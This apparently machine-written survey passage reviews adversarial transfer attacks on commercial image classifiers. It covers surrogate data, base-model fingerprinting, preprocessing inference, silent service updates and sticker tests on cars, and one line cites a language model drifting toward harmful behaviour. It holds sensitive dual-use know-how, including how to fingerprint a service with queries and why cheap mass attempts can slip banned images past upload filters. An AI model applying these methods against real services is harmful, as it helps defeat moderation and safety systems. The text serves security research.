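*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from largely the same group, includes the missing control. The researchers built two 15-class collections, A and B, from ImageNet. The two collections share ten class names but no images, and even classes with the same name have different contents. For example, "bird" includes jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees in B. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 surrogate and a DenseNet-121 target on each collection, so they could attack the same target with a surrogate trained on the same images and with one trained on different images.

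The table gives the targeted success rate in percent, with the share of all wrong answers in brackets. "FDA, extended" attacks five intermediate layers and the output layer together.

| Target and attack | Surrogate trained on the same collection | Surrogate trained on the other collection | Surrogate trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target B, TMIM | 21.4 (33.5) | 11.7 (37.8) | 3.3 (16.4) |
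| Target B, FDA, extended | 78.5 (81.8) | 63.1 (77.0) | 36.3 (48.8) |
| Target A, TMIM | 19.2 (29.9) | 11.4 (34.8) | 2.7 (12.6) |
| Target A, FDA, extended | 77.8 (80.9) | 56.2 (74.4) | 37.5 (47.8) |

When the attacker's model and the target had no training images in common, the stronger attack's targeted success fell by 15.4 points on one target and 21.6 on the other. It lost between a fifth and just over a quarter of its success, while TMIM lost more than 40% of its own. Untargeted success changed much less, falling by 5 to 7 points for the stronger attack and rising by 4 to 5 points for TMIM. Unshared training data is therefore a plausible reason for a targeted attack to do worse on a commercial service, but these results give little reason to expect a large fall in untargeted success.

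More surprisingly, the last column shows that the surrogate trained on all of ImageNet did worse than the surrogate trained on none of the target's pictures, even though its own training data included all of them. Its best targeted rate with any version of the attack was 45.5%. Sharing the target's training pictures mattered less than having a similar task, which here was sorting images into 15 broad classes rather than 1,000 narrow ones. Transfer was even weaker in the opposite direction. Surrogates trained on A or B produced the chosen class on a target trained on all of ImageNet only about 12% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet. The two experiments may have chosen their target classes differently, however.

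These figures probably understate the effect of private training data. A and B both come from ImageNet, so their pictures are similar in style, while a company's own photographs could differ much more. The surrogate was also trained on different pictures and a slightly different definition of "bird" from the target, and the figures don't separate these two effects. Each rate comes from one trained surrogate and one trained target, so random variation in training may explain some of the difference between the two drops.

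Architecture can matter more than data. When all models were trained on ImageNet, the extended attack with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate reached 77.1% on DenseNet-201, a larger network of the same family, but 24.4% on MobileNetV2. Attacks don't always transfer better within a family, though. A ResNet-50 surrogate did slightly worse on ResNet-152 than on DenseNet-121.

### A target built on a public base model

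An operator with a few thousand pictures can't train a large network from scratch, so they usually copy a public one, replace its last layer with one for their own classes, and train only the new layer or the last few. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018; a different group from the Wang of the 2026 review) studied attacks on such networks by someone who knows the base model but has no access to the finished one.

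Suppose the operator copied the first K layers and left them unchanged. The finished model S is then

$$S(x) = h\big(T_K(x)\big)$$

where T_K is the output of those K public layers and h stands for the private layers after them. The private layers receive nothing except T_K(x). If the attacker alters a picture x until T_K gives the same output as for some picture x_t of the chosen class, the model must return the same answer for both, whatever h contains. The attack therefore searches for the altered picture x′ that solves

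$$\min_{x'} \; \big\|T_K(x') - T_K(x_t)\big\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) < P$$

The distance d, called DSSIM, measures visible structural change and is 0 for identical pictures. Wang and colleagues set a limit P on d instead of limiting how much each pixel can change.

The attack comes close to one on an open model because its gradients pass through the target's own first K layers rather than through a similar network. It still falls short in one respect, because a small change to the picture rarely makes the two outputs match exactly, and the attacker can't see how close a match h requires.

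Wang and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks, of which three don't involve faces:

| Task | Base model | Layers the operator retrained | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris recognition, 1,000 people | VGG-16 | Only the last | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, 43 types | VGG-16 | The last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers, 102 types | ResNet-50 | All | 1.1% | 37.25% |

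The attacker's knowledge helped less the more the operator had retrained the model. The limits on visible change also differed between the tasks and were tightest for the flower pictures, which may explain some of this pattern. Another of the study's experiments gives stronger evidence because it kept the task and the limit the same. The researchers trained a second model on the same 102 flower types, starting from VGG-16 and replacing only the last layer. The targeted attack succeeded on 99.4% of attempts against this model, compared with 1.1% against the first. The two models still had different base architectures.

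The base model contributed little to the 100% untargeted rate on irises. The rate stayed near 100% whichever layer the attack was set to imitate, and the iris model was extremely sensitive to noise. Randomly removing 2% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 88% to 52%. The targeted rate is better evidence, because noise would seldom make the model identify an iris as one chosen person out of 1,000.

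Having the base model helps an attacker only if the attack uses the model's inner layers. Wang and colleagues also ran a standard white-box attack on the base models' final outputs, and fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images caused an error in the finished models. They attribute the failure to the replaced last layer. The attack also searches for the smallest change that fools its surrogate, and attacks of that kind did worst in Mao and colleagues' tests on cloud platforms.

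### Finding out which base model a service uses

The attacker can sometimes identify the base model with a few queries. When only the last layer is new, the finished model computes

$$S(x) = W_N\, T_{N-1}(x) + B_N$$

Here W_N and B_N are the new layer's weights and constant terms, and T_{N−1} is the output of the copied layers. For each candidate base model, the attacker makes a picture that brings that model's T_{N−1} as close to zero as possible. If the candidate is right, the first term is nearly zero, which leaves only B_N. The entries of B_N are nearly equal, so the target gives every class nearly the same score. If the candidate is wrong, the scores are as uneven as for any other picture.

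Wang and colleagues measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal. They tried seven candidates against seven finished models. The coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for a wrong one, so a cut-off of 0.1 separated them without error. The method even distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3 network that have the same architecture but different weights. With ten pictures per candidate, the test takes 70 queries.

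The coefficient needs a score for every class, but many services return only a short list of labels. The method also fails when the operator has retrained more than the last layer, as with the traffic-sign and flower models, where every candidate gave a coefficient above 0.839. That failure is still useful to an attacker, because the models it occurred on were also harder to attack.

Wang and colleagues then followed the public tutorials of three machine-learning platforms. Google's tutorial produced a flower classifier based on InceptionV3. The researchers correctly identified this base model using the fingerprint pictures, and their targeted attack succeeded 96.5% of the time. The 99.4% result came from Microsoft's toolkit, with settings other than the tutorial's defaults. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time on a classifier of ants and bees from the PyTorch tutorial, although with only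 two classes, any error counts as a targeted success. When the researchers retrained all layers of this model, the rate was still 87.4%, probably because the short, slow training recommended by the tutorial had hardly changed the weights. Knowing only that a model was fine-tuned is therefore of little use in judging how exposed it is.

The researchers built all these models themselves and attacked no deployed service. Their results show what a customer who followed the instructions would have received in 2018. This is useful evidence about a common practice, but it does not measure how often attacks on deployed services succeed.

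### A right guess compared with a wrong one

The gap between right and wrong candidates in the fingerprint test shows only how well the test identifies a base model. Wang and colleagues don't report how often an attack made on the wrong base model succeeds, though they could have measured this on the same grid of seven base models and seven finished ones.

A related experiment tested an attacker who knows the base model but imitates the wrong layer. On the iris model, targeted attacks succeeded at least 95.9% of the time at layer 13 and deeper, but less than 40% of the time at layer 10 and shallower. On the traffic-sign model, targeted success peaked at layer 10, the last layer the operator had left unchanged, and was lower at the layers on either side.

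The other experiment tested a defence in which the operator retrains every layer with a penalty that forces the model's inner outputs away from those of the base model. On the iris model, this cut targeted success from 100% to 12.6%, even though the attacker still had the right architecture and starting weights. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 88.3% to 91.0%. Untargeted success stayed at 94.8%, as expected for a model that noise can confuse. The retrained model may differ from its base more or less than two unrelated public networks differ from each other, so the 12.6% figure is only weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed if the attacker guessed the wrong base model.

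Later work has mostly assumed that the attacker guesses correctly. In the largest study, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues trained 352 models from 21 families of public base models, using four fine-tuning methods and four data sets. They tested about 20,000 combinations of surrogate and target, varying what the attacker knew about the target's data and training. They also tried a simple attack that uses only the base model and pushes its output for the altered picture away from its output for the original. This attack did better than a strong query attack and often came close to a white-box one. Access to the base model's weights helped the attacker about as much as all the other information about the target combined.

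That is good evidence that the operator's private data and settings are poor protection when the attacker knows the base model. It doesn't show how much a wrong guess about the base model would lower the success rate, because the surrogate and the target had the same base model in all of the roughly 20,000 combinations. The success rates also include errors that the target would have made without the attack.

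In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues similarly attack public image encoders without knowing whether the finished system classifies, segments or describes pictures. Their study covers 18 encoders and includes attacks made on one and tested on another. These tests compare guessing the right encoder with guessing the wrong one, but only for public models on the researchers' own machines. Two 2026 papers assume the attacker has downloaded the right encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* proposes a defence, and *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* proposes an attack that must produce a label chosen in advance. The assumption dates back to at least 2020, when *Headless Horseman* used only the target's feature layers, with no information about its labels, and reported lowering the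 accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 classifier by over 40%.

No controlled study of a deployed service appears to have measured how much knowing the base model helps an attacker. Such a study would need either two services that differ only in whether the attacker knows the base model, or one service attacked with the same pictures and budget using its true base model and a plausible wrong one. Attacks made with CLIP on commercial vision-language models don't provide this comparison, because the operators haven't published which encoders those models use.

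### Three meanings of disclosure

Researchers may call a target "disclosed" when its operator is named, when its base model is published, or when the vendor has been told about an attack. These three meanings have very different consequences for transfer.

In the cloud tests, the researchers knew they were sending their images to Google or Amazon, but not which network would process them. An attacker who knows the operator knows where to send queries and which documentation to read, but that knowledge does not include the model's gradients.

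An attacker can compute gradients from a published base model if the operator identifies the exact weights. Amazon disclosed in its documentation that its early service trained logistic regressions, but it didn't disclose any weights. The name "InceptionV3" is more informative but still covers at least two sets of weights. The attack by Wang and colleagues needs the right weights and a layer that the operator left nearly unchanged. Operators can also reveal the base model unintentionally. If a platform offers only a handful of base models and advertises its customers by name, an attacker targeting one of those customers has only a few models to check.

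Wang and colleagues shared their findings with researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook before publication. Such disclosure is a matter of research ethics and doesn't help an attacker, but it can affect the evidence. A vendor may change its product in response, and the published success rate would then describe a version no longer in use.

### Whether anyone can predict the fate of one picture

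Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that transfer attacks pose only a small threat to real systems, much smaller than average transfer rates suggest. An adversarial example transfers if the original and altered pictures lie on opposite sides of one of the target's decision boundaries. Those boundaries depend on the training data, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used to start training. An outsider might learn the first two but not the third, so nobody without the target's parameters can know whether a particular picture will work. Katzir and Elovici conclude that a spy, or a fugitive who has to pass an airport's face-recognition system, will avoid transfer attacks because they can't accept even a 20% chance of failure.

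In one experiment, 100 target networks differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. Researchers made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 handwritten digits. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets, and 2% of them gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, the averages were 36% and 23%. Very few examples fooled all the targets.

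The average transfer rates are low partly because of the attack used. It follows the surrogate's decision boundary and stops very close to it, so a slightly different boundary in the target is enough to make it fail. An attacker who wanted the attack to transfer would use the whole perturbation budget.

Their own figures also suggest that the outcome is more predictable than they claim. Examples made from some pictures transferred widely, while those made from others hardly transferred. For the digits, the share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 over all examples but only 0.02 among examples from the same digit. On CIFAR-10, the overall standard deviation was 0.45 around a mean of 0.36, which is close to the largest value possible. The figures would be almost the same if 39% of the examples each fooled 92% of the targets and the rest fooled none. The real distribution can't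 be that tidy, but an attacker who knows the training recipe could train a few dozen copies of the target, keep only the examples that fool nearly all of them, and expect most of those to work.

Katzir and Elovici reject using such laboratory models to predict transfer because two surrogates often disagreed. They ran the same attack on two surrogates with different starting weights and checked whether the two examples had the same effect on a target. When they excluded examples that fooled no target, the outcomes matched in only 27% of cases, or 14% under the stricter rule. But this compares two different altered pictures, so it doesn't test whether a single altered picture's results on several models predict its result on another. Excluding the examples that never transferred also removes many of the easiest predictions.

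Their argument is stronger when the attacker doesn't know what kind of model the target is. In a last experiment, they took the examples made on a neural network and tested them on 100 random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. How widely an example transferred among the neural networks had a correlation of only 0.24 with how widely it transferred among the forests. This is one of the few direct measurements of how well results on laboratory models predict whether an individual image will fool a different kind of target, and the prediction was poor. The experiment used handwritten digits, so it gives no figure for photographs sent to a commercial service.

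Even if individual outcomes were entirely unpredictable, the conclusion would hold only for attackers who can't afford to fail. Suppose a success is worth G to the attacker, a failure costs C, and a share p of the pictures succeeds. An attempt pays on average when

$$pG - (1-p)\,C > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

For a fugitive who would lose 99 times as much from a failure as he would gain from a success, p must exceed 99%. Someone posting banned pictures from throwaway accounts might lose only a hundredth as much from a failure as they gain from a success, so p need only exceed about 1%. Both digit averages, 8% and 2%, are above that. If 2% of 10,000 different pictures get past a filter, 200 appear on the site, even if the sender couldn't predict which ones.

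This calculation requires many different pictures, though their outcomes need not be independent. A sender who needs to get one particular picture through gains less from trying variants of it, because examples made from the same original tend to succeed or fail together. The sender also needs p to be above the threshold on that service, and laboratory rates predict p poorly. A small trial will show whether p is high enough if the sender can see which pictures were removed. An operator who blocks accounts after a few suspicious uploads raises C and can make the attack unprofitable.

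For most of the paper, Katzir and Elovici limit their claim to attackers who are sensitive to failure, but they drop that limit when they conclude that transfer is not much of a threat to real-world systems. They also think it unrealistic, in the vast majority of cases, for an attacker to know the target's parameters. But public base models make partial knowledge common, and on the iris model it was enough for 95.9% targeted success without access to the last layer. A fugitive relying on that attack would still have about a one in 24 chance of being caught.

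## Image preprocessing and unannounced model updates

An attacker who identifies a service's base model doesn't know how the service alters an image before the model receives it, or whether the operator has replaced the model since the last test. Even with an ideal surrogate, preprocessing or a model update can make an attack's success rate against the service differ from its transfer rate in the laboratory.

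### What each step does to a small perturbation

Downscaling usually replaces a group of neighbouring pixels with an average. Suppose four neighbouring pixels all have the value 120, the attacker can change each by up to 16, and the service halves the picture's width and height by averaging:

| Change to the four pixels | New values | Average | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| +16, −16, +16, −16 | 136, 104, 136, 104 | 120 | 0 |
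| +16, +16, +16, −16 | 136, 136, 136, 104 | 128 | 8 |
| +16, +16, +16, +16 | 136, 136, 136, 136 | 136 | 16 |

Resizing an image by averaging its pixels weakens a fine-grained pattern more than a smooth one. If each new pixel averages k old ones, random changes of ±16 shrink to about 16/√k. Reducing a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 merges about 21 pixels into one, which leaves random changes of about 3.5. Nearest-neighbour resizing instead keeps one pixel from each group and discards the others, so the change to the remaining pixel stays at 16.

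Cropping a 256 by 256 picture to its central 224 by 224 pixels discards 23% of the pixels, along with any changes the attacker made there, but leaves the rest intact.

Rounding colour values can remove an attacker's change or enlarge it. If a service keeps only 16 of the 256 levels for each colour value (4 bits), the remaining levels are 17 apart. A value of 119 rounds back to 119 if the attacker raises it by 8, but rounds up to 136 if the attacker raises it by 9.

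JPEG compression represents each block of eight by eight pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to very fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. At a quality setting of 75, the standard steps for brightness range from 5 for some smooth patterns to 61 for some fine ones. In a greyscale picture, random changes of ±16 to the pixels alter each of the 64 strengths by about 16. A step of 5 preserves most of that change, while a step of 50 usually removes it where the original picture had little fine detail.

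### The cost of ignoring preprocessing

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how much these steps hinder attacks that query the target and see only its top label. They put one step at a time in front of a public ResNet-18: cropping, three kinds of resizing, rounding, JPEG compression, and compression or noise removal by a neural network. They compared standard attacks with modified ones that take the step into account.

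A standard attack wastes queries when preprocessing makes some of its slightly altered copies of the picture identical. If the service only crops or resizes, the modified attack can work on pictures that already have the model's input size. After finding an adversarial example x′ at that size, it looks for the full-size picture z that is closest to the original x and that the preprocessing step t turns into x′:

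$$\min_z \|z - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad t(z) = x'$$

For rounding and compression, the modified attack favours changes that the step preserves.

The table shows the average L2 norm of the change that the HopSkipJump attack needed to cause any wrong label. The last column is a new calculation that converts the standard attack's result into an average change per pixel value, scaled so that the model without preprocessing has a value of 1.0. The calculation assumes that the rounding and compression tests used 224 by 224 images.

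| Preprocessing | Standard attack | Modified attack | Standard attack, change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 1.0 |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Neural compression | 25.1 | 15.8 | 7.0 |

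With bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels, the standard attack needed a change seven times as large in L2 norm as without preprocessing. But the L2 norm adds up changes over the whole picture, and the larger picture has 21 times as many pixels, so the average change per pixel value rose by only about half. With cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, the average didn't rise. Most transfer attacks limit the change to each pixel separately, so changing pixels that the service discards doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Measured per pixel, JPEG and neural compression hinder an attack more than resizing does.

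The modified attack needed a smaller change with JPEG compression (1.5) than the standard attack needed with no preprocessing (3.6). This is probably because rounding enlarges some changes, and an attacker who knows the preprocessing steps can choose those. Compression is therefore an unreliable defence against someone who knows the settings.

Sitawarin and colleagues also found a way to identify the preprocessing settings by querying the system. They first look for two pictures that differ by one level in a single pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Because the pictures are so similar, nearly any further change that reaches the model will alter at least one of the labels. To test a guess such as "bilinear resizing to 224 by 224", they change both pictures in a way that this step would erase. If the labels stay the same in repeated trials, the guess is probably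 right.

They tried this on ImageNet classifiers hosted on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where they could check most answers against published settings. They needed an average of 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 for a JPEG quality setting and 632 for a resize to any size between 200 and 800 pixels. When they considered only resizing settings that at least two models used, 49 queries were enough. The method fails if the attacker's list of guesses doesn't include the right step. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) also improved query attacks by exploiting the resizing step, and demonstrated the problem on a commercial image-analysis service.

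The sevenfold figure doesn't apply to a query-free attack, because the attacker sends no queries, but the service's preprocessing can still erase the attacker's changes to the image. Every label the service returns reflects that preprocessing, so a query attacker learns about it while building the image. A transfer attacker can't identify it by trial and can only prepare for it, by assuming a common resize and crop or by computing gradients on randomly resized copies, as DIM does.

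The drop in transfer rate from an ordinary resize and crop can be small. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* restored these steps, which many earlier tests had skipped, for each public target. For adversarial examples made with plain I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 at 8/255, the average share that fooled the targets fell from 13.8% to 12.2%.

### Compression and resizing in recent tests

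Some of the best recent measurements come from detectors of AI-generated images, because people often encounter such images after a website has compressed them. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) reports recall, the share of generated images that a detector catches, so lower recall means a more successful attack. When an attack called MIG transferred to detectors it wasn't made on, recall was 45.8%. Compressing or resizing the images changed this by less than four percentage points: recall was 46.4% after JPEG compression at quality 75, 49.5% after halving the resolution and 45.0% after doubling it.

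For another attack, MuMoDIG, JPEG compression lowered recall from 51.1% to 45.8%. Compression may have caused this drop without strengthening the attack, because it can make a detector miss generated images that nobody has attacked. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) separates compression's effect on the attack from its effect on the image. Light compression weakened the perturbation and slightly helped the detectors, but stronger compression damaged the images enough to outweigh this benefit. A study that reports attack success after compression therefore needs a baseline of compressed, unattacked images.

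The loss also depends on the target. In *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such detectors, success against detectors built on CLIP fell from 86.5–97.6% without compression to 45.2–67.2% after JPEG compression at quality 75. Detectors built on convolutional networks remained easier to fool, at 55.6–83.2% after compression. The attacks weren't designed to withstand compression, and *RAID* measured transfer to unseen detectors separately, so these figures don't show how much transfer survives compression. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), JPEG compression or resizing reduced success against GPT-4o and GPT-5 only slightly.

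Adversarial images built by querying the target can be more fragile than transferred ones. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), only 15.33% of the images made with the Square attack still worked after JPEG compression. Transfer attacks usually use the whole perturbation budget, but a query attack can stop just past the target's decision boundary, where slight damage to the image can restore the original label.

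The order of compression and attack also matters. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that FGSM reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, to 23.4%. When the images were compressed before the attack, accuracy fell to 8.5%. An attacker could compress images first without knowing anything about the service, but the test used the target's own gradients, so it doesn't show whether the advantage transfers to other models.

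Face recognition provides the clearest evidence that preprocessing alone can stop an attack. A recognition system first runs a detector to find the face, then crops and resizes the picture around it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the target's exact recognition network and varied only the preprocessing. They tested three attack methods on 3,000 photographs of 300 people, using seven public face detectors and four ways of resizing.

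When the attacker and the service used the same face detector, the attacks succeeded almost every time. A different detector crops the face differently, which shifts and rescales the perturbation, and this lowered success by up to 78 percentage points. The resizing method made little difference. The loss also depended on which side used which detector. With MediaPipe and OpenCV, the LowKey attack succeeded 22% of the time one way round and 95% with the detectors swapped. When Croft and colleagues computed the attack over several crops and resizing methods at once, transfer improved by up to 27%, so an attacker can recover part of the loss without knowing the service's detector.

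For an ordinary image-labelling service, resizing and moderate compression are more likely to explain a modest drop in attack success than a fall from near-certain success to near-certain failure. The drop could be much larger for a service that locates and crops an object before classifying it.

### Image services that changed without notice

Operators can change the preprocessing, the model or the list of labels without changing the service's name or address. For *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues sent the same photographs to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's image-labelling services about every eight days, during two periods within 11 months of 2018 and 2019. One service, unnamed in the paper, changed its top label for 16.19% of 1,650 personal photographs and 5.85% of 5,000 public ones. The operators didn't tell developers about such changes.

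This can produce false successes in an attack study that counts any change in the top label. If the researchers record the labels of the original photographs months before they send the adversarial examples, an update of this size could add 6 to 16 percentage points to the success rate of an attack that does nothing. Two of the services also changed the capitalisation of their labels during the study, and a case-sensitive comparison would have counted some of these changes as new labels.

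The largest record of such changes is HAPI, a collection of about 1.76 million answers from commercial services between 2020 and 2022. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, sent the same test sets to each service again after months or years. Their vision tasks were recognising facial emotions (Google, Microsoft and Face++), labelling images (Google, Microsoft and Everypixel) and reading text in photographs (Google, iFLYTEK and Tencent). These are some of the changes in accuracy:

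| Task | Service | Test set | Period | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion | Microsoft | FER+ | 2020 to 2022 | +3.0 |
| Facial emotion | Google | EXPW | 2020 to 2022 | −1.1 |
| Image labels | Google | PASCAL | 2020 to 2022 | −1 |
| Image labels | Google | MIR | 2020 to 2022 | +3.7 |
| Image labels | Microsoft | COCO | 2020 to 2022 | +10 |
| Image labels | Everypixel | COCO | 2020 to 2022 | −20 |
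| Text in photographs | Google | ReCTS | March to August 2022 | +4 |

Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and test set, but this figure includes speech and text services. Of the 12 combinations for facial emotion recognition, only the two in the table changed by at least one percentage point. Changes were larger and more common among the image-labelling services.

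Accuracy can also hide changes to individual images. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the prediction overlap between two dates:

$$PO(t_1,t_2) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\{f(x,t_1) = f(x,t_2)\}$$

D is the test set, and f(x,t) is the service's answer for image x at time t. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Microsoft's accuracy on one set of faces stayed at 71.7% even though about 3% of its answers changed, because the update corrected some errors and introduced others.

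On COCO, Everypixel returned exactly the same labels for fewer than 30% of the images. One added or missing label counts as a change, so many of the other images may have kept most of their labels. Chen and colleagues suspect that Everypixel stopped returning some correct labels because they had low confidence. Under the label-mapping rule that Mao and colleagues used, a service that starts returning fewer labels could look easier to attack even if its model hasn't changed.

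The changes were also irregular. Between March and August 2022, Google's text reader changed its output for more than 80% of the images in one test set, while the image-labelling services barely changed. The record has some gaps, such as the lack of 2022 output from Face++ in HAPI for one of the emotion test sets, which *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) notes.

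### Detecting a change with fewer queries

*Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) found accuracy changes of more than one percentage point between 2020 and 2021 in 12 of 36 combinations. Facial emotion recognition, the only vision task, accounted for two of the 12. Repeating a full test before each experiment costs money, but the study also introduced MASA, a method for detecting such changes with fewer queries.

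MASA compares two confusion matrices, tables showing how often a service gives each label to each true class. It divides the test images into groups by true class and difficulty, and samples more heavily from large groups and from groups with varied answers. If group g contains a share p_g of the images and μ_{g,j} is the share of its images that receive label j, the best number of queries for the group is proportional to

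$$p_g\sqrt{1-\sum_j \mu_{g,j}^2}$$

Suppose 80% of the images are easy, and the service gives 98% of them one label and 2% another. The other 20% are hard, and the service splits them evenly between two labels. Out of 1,000 queries, random sampling would use about 200 on the hard images, while the formula assigns them about 470. The service's answers aren't known in advance, so MASA updates its estimates after each query. It reached the same accuracy as random sampling with up to 90% fewer queries.

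MASA monitors a model's behavior on ordinary images, so researchers who study attacks would need a further check. An update could leave the confusion matrix unchanged but alter the model's response to adversarial examples, which lie in parts of the input space where ordinary photographs are rare.

No later audit of commercial image services appears to match the scale of HAPI, and recent work on unannounced changes mostly concerns language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which a single version of a model gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. Vision-language models may vary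 in the same way, so researchers should send the same image several times in one day before attributing a different answer to an update.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but changes how it delivers it, and product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model. New resizing or compression settings would be a form of version drift. In both cases, nothing in an old audit result shows that it is out of date. Similarly, *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that compliance documents may describe a different model from the one customers use.

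### Comparing attacks tested in different months

Suppose researchers test attack X on a service in January and attack Y in May. X succeeds on 60% of the images and Y on 50%, so X looks stronger. But if they send X's images again in May and only 45% succeed, the ten-point difference splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Y_{May}-X_{Jan}}_{-10} = \underbrace{Y_{May}-X_{May}}_{+5} + \underbrace{X_{May}-X_{Jan}}_{-15}$$

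Y is five points better than X on the service as it was in May, a difference hidden by the later change in the service. In a small test, sampling error could also explain a difference of this size. Running all the attacks within a few days, in mixed order, avoids most of the problem of the service changing between tests. Publishing the adversarial images also lets others repeat the comparison later.

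Changes of this kind have affected attack studies. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that the efficiency of the same query attack on Google Cloud Vision differed greatly between January and May 2019. The researchers think that Google was making the service more robust. But updates don't always help the defender. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) reports that Microsoft's emotion recogniser became easier to copy between 2020 and 2021, while a model from Amazon became slightly harder to copy.

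### Old adversarial images sent again

The most direct way to test whether adversarial images survive model updates is to send the same images to the same services later. *Face-Off* (2020) did this with altered photographs of faces. The researchers made the images in August 2018, tested them on three commercial face-recognition services, and sent them again in August 2020. The images still fooled all three services, though to varying degrees, so age alone is not a reason to assume that adversarial images have stopped working. The result doesn't show that they survive every update, because outsiders can't tell how much each operator had retrained its model in those two years.

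*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) found that attacks persisted much less across successive public models. The study tested tools that alter people's photographs before posting to prevent face recognition. One attack transferred well to models from its own time but had almost no effect on later ones. The two studies are compatible if the commercial services had changed less than the public models. About 500,000 people had downloaded the first version of one of these tools, Fawkes, and switching to a newer version would not have protected the pictures they had already posted.

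No study appears to have retested a large set of old adversarial images on a general image-labelling service. The paper on Google Cloud Vision says the service has become more robust and gives as an example the single image that Ilyas and colleagues had published, but one image isn't enough to estimate a rate.

How much an attack needs to survive model updates depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants a posted photograph to stay unrecognisable needs the perturbation to work on every model that anyone later runs on it, but a perturbation that gets a banned picture past an upload filter only has to fool the filter in use that day, unless the operator rescans old uploads.

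## Traffic-sign recognition in cars and a commercial phishing detector

In traffic-sign recognition and phishing detection, the image model is only one component, so an adversarial example can fool the model without fooling the system. A car's camera photographs a sign many times as the car approaches, whereas someone who uploads a banned picture needs to fool a filter only once. A phishing detector may run several models on the same web page.

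### Stickers on signs, tested on four cars

Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera behind the windscreen and display them to the driver. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether stickers that hide a sign from public object detectors (models that find and name the objects in a picture) also hide it from these cars. This team, which is separate from the two earlier groups led by a Wang, presented the study at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

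The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which one they did not test, and called the four tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises only STOP signs, C3 and C4 only speed-limit signs, and C2 both. The tests used a 25 mph speed-limit sign.

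The team chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because the original papers had already shown transfer with printed stickers. A sticker can change part of a sign completely, so the usual perturbation budget doesn't apply. None of the three papers had released its code, so the team rebuilt the attacks. On the original surrogates, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Failures on the cars are therefore unlikely to be due to poor reimplementation.

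The team made each attack separately on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested the results on five pairings of car and sign, for 30 combinations in total. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a STOP sign before reaching it or a speed-limit sign on passing it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every run.

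| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | STOP sign, C1 | STOP sign, C2 | Speed limit, C2 to C4 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 10% |
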